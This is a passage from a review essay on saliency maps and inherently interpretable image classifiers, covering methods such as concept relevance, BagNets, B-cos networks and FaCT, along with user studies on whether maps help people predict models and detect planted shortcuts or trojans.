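$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,j \in \theta\,] \cdot R_j$$

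Here $\theta$ is the set of units the user wants to follow. All other units at the chosen layer pass nothing on. This gives a separate map for each channel (the output of one learned filter) instead of a single map for the whole decision. To learn what a channel represents, Achtibat and colleagues look for the pictures in which it contributed most to a class score. They argue that this is better than the usual search for pictures that activate it most, because a unit can be very active without affecting the output.

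For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary map was brightest on the head. The separate maps showed channels for a red spot and for black eyes there, but the most relevant feature overall was the dotted pattern on the body. Someone who saw only the ordinary map would probably have concluded that the head mattered most.

Another pair of examples is directly relevant to Rudin's flute. Four channels in a VGG-16 network respond to buttons, and they activate in similar places whether the picture shows a remote control or a laptop. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons counted in favour and one for keyboard keys counted against. For "laptop computer", the signs were nearly reversed. The network responded differently to the same region for each class, which a single map of active regions can't show.

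Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether such a channel matters to the output. In a photograph of a safe with a watermark, they found the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark and set them to zero one after another. The filters helped the network recognise the safe, but it didn't need them. In a user study, people judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With these explanations, they were right 89% of the time when it had and 73% when it hadn't, compared with 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM.

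People still choose the names, and Achtibat and colleagues write that labels such as "red spot" rest on their own subjective reading of the example pictures. The shares of relevance also depend on the propagation rule, so they carry the uncertainty described in earlier sections. A single filter can have several uses. The one that responded most clearly to watermark lettering also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

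Tracing relevance down through several layers shows which simpler features contribute to a more complex one. For a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel for "animal on a branch" to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Research on circuits traces similar connections through the network's weights. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its view with wheels in the lower part. Unlike a map of pixels, this describes how the network gets from one pattern to another.

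Cammarata and colleagues later tested one such description, their account of how a group of curve detectors works. They set the weights of new detectors by hand to follow that account, then used them to replace the trained ones. This restored part of the accuracy that the network lost without any curve detectors. But the work is slow, and it covers small pieces of an old network. *Zoom In* also found that the network spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs, so units don't match concepts one to one.

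### When the map is the calculation

Another option is to build a model whose map needs no interpretation method. The simplest example is a linear model such as the boat classifier, where a map of the contributions shows the whole calculation. Linear models of raw pixels are poor at recognising photographs, though, so the interesting question is how close a good classifier can come to having such a complete map.

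A BagNet's heatmap comes close to showing what the model computed. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed a ResNet-50 so that it processes small squares of the picture separately. The network gives each square a score for every class, then averages those scores to get the class scores for the whole picture. The heatmap therefore shows the values used in the last step of the calculation. The order of the squares makes no difference. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

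Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with a standard ResNet-50. The figures give the share of ImageNet photographs for which the right class was among the model's first five answers:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% |
| BagNet, squares of 33 by 33 pixels | 86.4% |
| BagNet, squares of 17 by 17 pixels | 80.3% |
| BagNet, squares of 9 by 9 pixels | 70.0% |

The maps are good at revealing when a model relies on odd features. One BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. The network also classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of some green cucumber.

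Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet heatmaps to choose which patches to hide from ordinary networks. With 100 patches hidden, the average probability of a ResNet-50's leading class was 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the size of the squares. When four attribution methods with full access to the ResNet-50 chose the patches, it was 0.38 to 0.55. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that BagNets and ordinary networks use similar parts of the picture. But the gap may also arise because gradient methods highlight scattered pixels, which makes them poor at choosing patches, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary networks work like BagNets.

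How a square gets its score remains unexplained. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that by interpretability they mean only the way the model combines the evidence from the squares. For each square, a deep network still turns 3,267 colour values into a thousand class scores. The map highlights the squares that counted towards "tench", but a person has to recognise that they show fingers.

B-cos networks keep the view of the whole picture and change the basic unit instead. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit also multiplies the sum by a measure of how well the inputs match the weights:

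$$\text{output} = (\hat w \cdot x)\; |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}$$

Here $\hat w$ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine is 1 or −1 when inputs and weights lie along the same line and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a given picture, the matching factor is just a number, so it can be folded into the weights. Each layer is then a plain weighted sum, and so is the whole network:

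$$S_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}(x)\, x_i$$

For each picture, a B-cos network's score reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and its map shows the terms of that sum. A ReLU network's score also reduces to a weighted sum, but the network usually adds constants that a gradient-times-input map omits. B-cos networks have no such constants, except for the position codes in their transformer versions. Their input also encodes each colour twice, once as brightness and once as darkness, so a black object such as a camera can contribute to the sum.

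*B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the design, reports only minor losses in accuracy and some extra computation. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023), the strongest versions ranked the correct class first for over 80% of ImageNet photographs, similar to conventional networks. A larger $B$ forces the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to, which makes the maps clearer but slightly lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B = 1.25$ to 92.4% at $B = 2.5$.

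A saliency map can mislead even when its values sum exactly to the output. Suppose a B-cos unit with $B = 2$ has weights $(1, 0)$ and inputs $(0.3, 0.4)$. The weighted sum is 0.3 and the cosine between the weights and inputs is 0.6, so the output is their product, 0.18. The map assigns 0.18 to the first input and 0 to the second. But if the second input drops to zero, the cosine becomes 1 and the output rises to 0.3. The second input affects the output by changing the unit's effective weights, which the map treats as fixed. The map fully accounts for the last multiplication but doesn't show how the image produced those weights.

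### Adding up concepts

FaCT combines a B-cos network with a list of learned concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, point out that B-cos maps highlight pixels without showing which concepts the model uses. Single units don't fill the gap, since one unit may serve both watermarks and whiskers. FaCT therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

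$$F \approx \sum_k u_k V_k, \qquad \text{with most } u_k = 0$$

Each $V_k$ is one learned direction, or concept, and $u_k$ is how strongly it is present. FaCT has 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and usually only 16 or 32 of them may be active at any one position in the layer. FaCT passes the rewritten activations on to the later layers, whereas people often run a sparse autoencoder beside a finished network, as a kind of dictionary. The class score in FaCT therefore depends only on the concepts. Because the later layers are B-cos layers, the score splits exactly into one contribution per concept. In one picture, a concept for yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Each concept also has its own exact map of pixels.

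In one example, the model labelled a photograph of basketball players "volleyball". The B-cos maps for the two classes didn't reveal why the model had confused them. The concept list came much closer to explaining the error, because it showed that a ball, jerseys, sports shirts and limbs had contributed to both scores, while one further concept supported only volleyball and another only basketball.

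To test how the concepts affected the output, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed them from the calculation, largest contribution first, on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. The class score fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by a method based on random removals. In the earlier layers, a few concepts were active in every picture, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that these are averages needed to rebuild any activation. FaCT's ranking still did better when these concepts had to stay in, but part of each score evidently comes from something that isn't a concept in the ordinary sense.

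FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks. However, its explanations apply only to FaCT itself, not to the network it started from or the ordinary networks people already use. The names given to its concepts are also interpretations. When the researchers let software choose the names, it labeled the concept for limbs "flexible".

### Must an explanation state the mechanism?

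Rudin concludes from the shortcomings of saliency maps that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable in themselves, because any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin disputes that such models are usually less accurate, but most of the evidence for this position comes from tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes, rather than photographs.

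The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that good explanations often get something wrong. Scientists explain with idealised models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still explains why squeezing a gas raises its pressure. Fleisher argues that methods such as LIME can work the same way. The simple function LIME fits around one picture misrepresents the network, but it may still let someone understand what the network's output depends on.

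In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan accepts the comparison but argues that an explanation can contain falsehoods only if someone shows that each distortion serves the explanation's purpose. Otherwise, the explanation may be deceptive. Sullivan finds that the leading feature-importance methods do not yet meet this standard, and suggests ways to repair them.

It seems right to distinguish simplifications whose limits we know from those whose limits we don't. Physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down because they have measured real gases at high pressure. The map of the two zebra stripes leaves out whether the model responds to brightness or to contrast, and a viewer can't learn from the map when that omission matters. It is harmless if the question is what happens when the white stripe is covered, but it leaves the viewer unable to answer how the model would respond to a white horse.

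A simplified account of a model has to do more than match its predictions. In an example of Rudin's, a model predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again. Race is correlated with both, so a simple rule based on race could match many of the model's predictions, even though the model doesn't use race. But if someone changes a person's race in the data and leaves age and record alone, the rule's prediction changes and the model's doesn't. A simplified account has to predict the effects of such changes correctly, at least the ones its users care about. If it does, it is hard to see why a doctor or an auditor who only wants to know how the output depends on the picture should also ask for the mechanism.

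An engineer who wants to change a network needs to know how it computes its outputs, because the same repair can have different effects on two networks that produce the same outputs by different steps. Achtibat and colleagues looked inside a network and found that a filter for watermark lettering is also used to recognise pumas, which no experiment on pictures of safes would have revealed. They warn that deleting the filter to stop the network relying on watermarks could make it worse at recognising pumas.

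## Do the maps help people predict and correct a model?

A saliency map is useful to a doctor or an auditor only if it teaches them something true about the network, though they may not need to know its mechanism. Researchers have tested this by giving people tasks with known answers, such as predicting the model's next output or finding a deliberately planted fault. People learn a good deal about a model just by watching its answers, so a group that sees maps has to do better than a group that sees only the answers, but not every study includes this comparison.

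### Predicting the next answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, asked 1,150 people recruited online to predict how a classifier would label new photographs. Each participant completed three rounds, studying five photographs with the classifier's answers and then predicting its answers for seven others. One group saw only photographs and answers. Six groups also saw maps while they studied, each from a different method. An eighth group saw placebo maps, which mark the conspicuous parts of a photograph without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map might have revealed the answer. After screening, about 30 people remained in each group for each task.

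In the first of three tasks, an InceptionV1 network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because its training photographs were biased. In the second, the classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which most people can't do by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 classified kit foxes and red foxes, which it often confuses. In the first and third tasks, half of the model's answers that participants saw were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.

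These are the shares of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests:

| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Placebo map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
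| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped people with the dogs. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reliably helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The gain of 20 percentage points from Grad-CAM is the best evidence in this section that people can learn how a model behaves from a map, because the experiment included both a group without maps and a placebo.

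Colin and colleagues think the maps didn't help with the foxes because, as with the cat's fur and outline, a map shows only which part of an image matters, not what about that part matters. The husky classifier's rule depended only on location, so once participants noticed that the bright area lay on the snow, they could easily state the rule and apply it to a new photograph. If the maps for both fox classes highlight the ears, participants still don't know which property of the ears matters. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the data cover only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways.

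### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can tell when a model is wrong, which is a different skill from predicting its answers. The research involved 950 online participants, 50 for each of 19 small studies. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with a single prediction and its map, and said whether the prediction seemed correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. With Grad-CAM maps, people accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

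In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. For those same wrong predictions, they identified the species the model had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore gave participants some information about what the model had predicted, but little about whether it was right. This is not very surprising, because the calculation of a map doesn't use the correct label.

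Participants who were shown four BagNet heatmaps identified the model's choice for 50.4% of its correct predictions and 30.0% of its wrong ones. BagNet's class scores are averages of its heatmap values, so participants only had to pick the map with the strongest colours, but the maps apparently looked too similar to compare by eye.

The participants still valued the explanations. They said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they preferred it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

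In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 graduates in information and communication technology to predict how a ResNet-50 would perform on 12 classes of image. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of the class the network would label correctly. They also judged which of six further photographs it would get right. Each participant saw only one kind of map.

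| Map | Average error in the estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | about 40% |

Grad-CAM did reliably better than LIME on both measures and better than guided backpropagation on the first. But the experiment had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether any of the methods helped. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because a ResNet-50 labels roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the sampled photographs were typical, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time. The three groups did not differ in how satisfied they were or how much they trusted the maps and the classifier.

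People can also be confidently wrong about what a map shows. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the concept test TCAV, showed 50 people Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for two of the networks they had trained on photographs with a word written at the bottom. Participants rated how important the picture and the caption had been to each network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For the cab images, both networks relied mainly on the picture, but participants thought the caption mattered more for one network and saw no difference for the other. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever people got the right answer from one method's maps, they did not get it from the other's, so a user who knew only one of the methods would have had no warning.

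### Do automatic scores foretell which maps help?

Deletion and localisation scores have so far been poor predictors of which maps people can use, so they can't yet replace studies with participants. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much it had helped participants and found a weak relation, possibly with better scores going to less helpful maps. Some of the least useful maps for the dogs and leaves had among the best scores. In HIVE, three measures of how well a Grad-CAM map falls on the object had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

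Kares and colleagues computed seven scores for their maps. Guided backpropagation came first on four of them, including deletion (0.069 against 0.127 for Grad-CAM and 0.128 for LIME, where lower is better), although people made the best estimates with Grad-CAM. They also checked, within each method, whether people did better on classes whose maps scored well. The most promising score was the share of the map that fell on the object, which was associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but not reliably for LIME. Some other scores were associated with *worse* estimates. For example, people made worse estimates on classes whose LIME maps had better insertion scores. With only 12 classes, one or two unusual ones could produce such a pattern, so these associations are weak evidence.

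These results rule out choosing a map for human users by its automatic score alone. Deletion may still be a good measure of faithfulness, because a map might describe the model well in a form that people can't use, as the BagNet heatmaps did.

### Finding a planted fault

Developers mostly want maps for a different purpose, to find out when a model has learned something it shouldn't have. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted such a fault by pasting every bird in a dataset onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network they trained classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in them. The maps from most methods correctly put much of their score on the background.

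The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Many participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mostly citing its predictions. The maps would hardly have helped them, because a network trained on a mislabelled picture produced nearly the same map for it as a network that had learned the correct label.

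In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a weakness in the bird and dog test. A network trained on those pictures can recognise the animals without the backgrounds, so a map that marks the dog isn't necessarily wrong. To avoid this problem, they randomly assigned labels to photographs of birds and then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must be using it, and nearly all of the map's score should fall on the altered region.

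Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached over 95% accuracy. None of the five methods reliably put its score on the correct regions. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, where a random map would have put 40%. Changing the alteration's visibility had no consistent effect, except that SHAP found larger watermarks more easily. The maps were also better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, even though a missing watermark was the network's only reason for a negative answer. The 2026 watermark experiment found the same weakness.

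Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted trojans, faults that an attacker might use, in a ResNet-50. When a small smiley was pasted anywhere into a photograph, the model classified the photograph as a bullfrog 95.8% of the time. They ran 16 attribution methods on photographs containing such stickers and measured how well each map correlated with the sticker's position. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but not by much.

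This test slightly favors occlusion, because a method that covers compact squares is ideally suited to finding a compact sticker. It puts methods that produce scattered dots at a disadvantage, because the dots correlate poorly with a solid patch even when most of them land on it. The test was also easier than real use for all 16 methods, because the photographs already contained the trigger, and an engineer looking for an unknown fault usually has no such photographs. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend tools that generate pictures of possible triggers from scratch. But when they tested nine such tools on 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options, people succeeded no more than half of the time with any single tool.

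### Faults that nobody suspects

The difference between a known and an unknown fault is the subject of Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of children's hands, and added a hospital's tag to the pictures in one of five age groups, the one labelled "pre-puberty". A network counted as faulty if adding the tag to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that group. The researchers compared maps with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical:

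| Comparison | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, picture with tag: its map against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, picture with tag: its map against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Picture without tag: the faulty network's map against the sound network's | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the map can help someone who already suspects the tag, because it highlights the tag in a tagged picture. But the second row shows that the map highlights the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it, so it also raises a false alarm. The bottom row describes a user who has never thought of the tag and looks only at pictures without one. With guided backpropagation, the two networks produce similar maps, so this user sees no sign of a problem. The gradient maps differ more, but that may not help, because this index also counts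 noise as a difference and the user has only one network to look at. When the planted clue was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods worked poorly, even for someone who knew about the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Again the participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model, and this time some of them saw only its predictions. These are the median ratings for the faulty model:

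| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation worked for people who had no warning, and that only the concept scores worked for those who had one. This slightly understates the effect of the maps, which raised some doubt and lowered the median from 4 to 3. But a 3 doesn't stop anyone from deploying a model, and the warning made the maps no more useful. Concept scores may have done better because they name the possible shortcut, so a warned participant can find "tag" in a list and read its score. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes its own way of comparing explanation methods and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may detect even unknown shortcuts.

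### An audit that worked

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), who found shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, also had a suspicion, and they could test it. They knew that such classifiers learned from two separate sources. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came mostly from figures in scientific articles, while the more than 100,000 other X-rays came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources would therefore predict the disease. Their networks also lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another region, which showed a problem before anyone had looked at a saliency map.

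The maps then suggested which features the model might be using. They often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Sometimes they marked the lungs, where the disease shows. To find out which of these features affected the predictions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an X-ray labelled positive for COVID-19 and one labelled negative. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray and lowered them for the positive one, by more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image, a position more typical of the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the odds.

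DeGrave and colleagues point out that testing a model in a new hospital won't expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in both collections. If such a clue happens to correlate with the disease in both places, the model will look accurate in the new hospital for the wrong reason, which a map might reveal but accuracy figures can't.

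A small calculation shows how the work divides between the map and the test. Suppose that one network in ten relies on a tag. The map marks the tag in 90% of the networks that use it and in 60% of those that don't. Swapping the tag changes the answer in 95% of the networks that use it and in 5% of the others. If the two checks err independently, the odds multiply:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{9}}_{\text{before}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{0.90}{0.60}}_{\text{map}} \times \underbrace{\tfrac{0.95}{0.05}}_{\text{swap}} = \tfrac{19}{6}$$

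In this made-up example, a bright tag on the map raises the probability that the network uses the tag from 10% to only 14%, and swapping the tag then raises it to 76%. Without the map, the swap alone would have raised it to 68%, so the map adds very little evidence. The map is useful mainly because it gave somebody the idea of swapping the tag. The false alarms in the hand X-rays suggest that maps can add little evidence in practice too.

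Users can test whether their chosen maps distinguish a network that uses a feature from one that doesn't. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before the real audit, in which developers train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check that the maps find it. Because maps can also highlight features a network doesn't use, developers could also train a network that is certain not to use the feature. If the maps look the same for both networks, they can't help users tell whether a model relies on that feature.

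Without such a check or an edit, a highlighted feature is only a suspected shortcut. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps of another network highlighted the lower lungs and the heart's edges, but also wires, tubes and annotations. The study rightly describes these as only "possibly" shortcuts. The network may rely on a tube because very ill patients have them, or the map may highlight the tube simply because it stands out in the image.

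### Doctors and single patients

A radiologist may want a map simply to see where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared maps from seven methods with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods located the findings significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which are presumably the ones where a doctor would most want help. The maps were more accurate when the model was more confident. As with the outlines of objects, a map that scores poorly here may still be faithful to the model, but it is less useful to a doctor trying to locate disease.

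The most direct evidence on medical decisions comes from a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a sound model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions. For the biased models, these highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

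Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt doctors' performance far more than the sound model helped it, and adding heatmaps barely reduced the harm. The improvement of 2.3 points (2.2 from the rounded figures in the table) was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible, but the study rules out an effect large enough to keep most doctors from being misled by a biased model.

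These clinicians had a much harder task than the people who learned the husky classifier's rule. That rule depended on a visible part of the image, and participants saw 15 examples from the same classifier before their last test. A clinician who sees a bright patch on a bone has to guess from a handful of cases that the model is estimating the patient's age, and can't alter the X-ray and run the model again. Before giving the model to its doctors, a hospital can collect maps for hundreds of patients, compare the model's errors across age groups, and rerun the model on X-rays with suspicious features edited.
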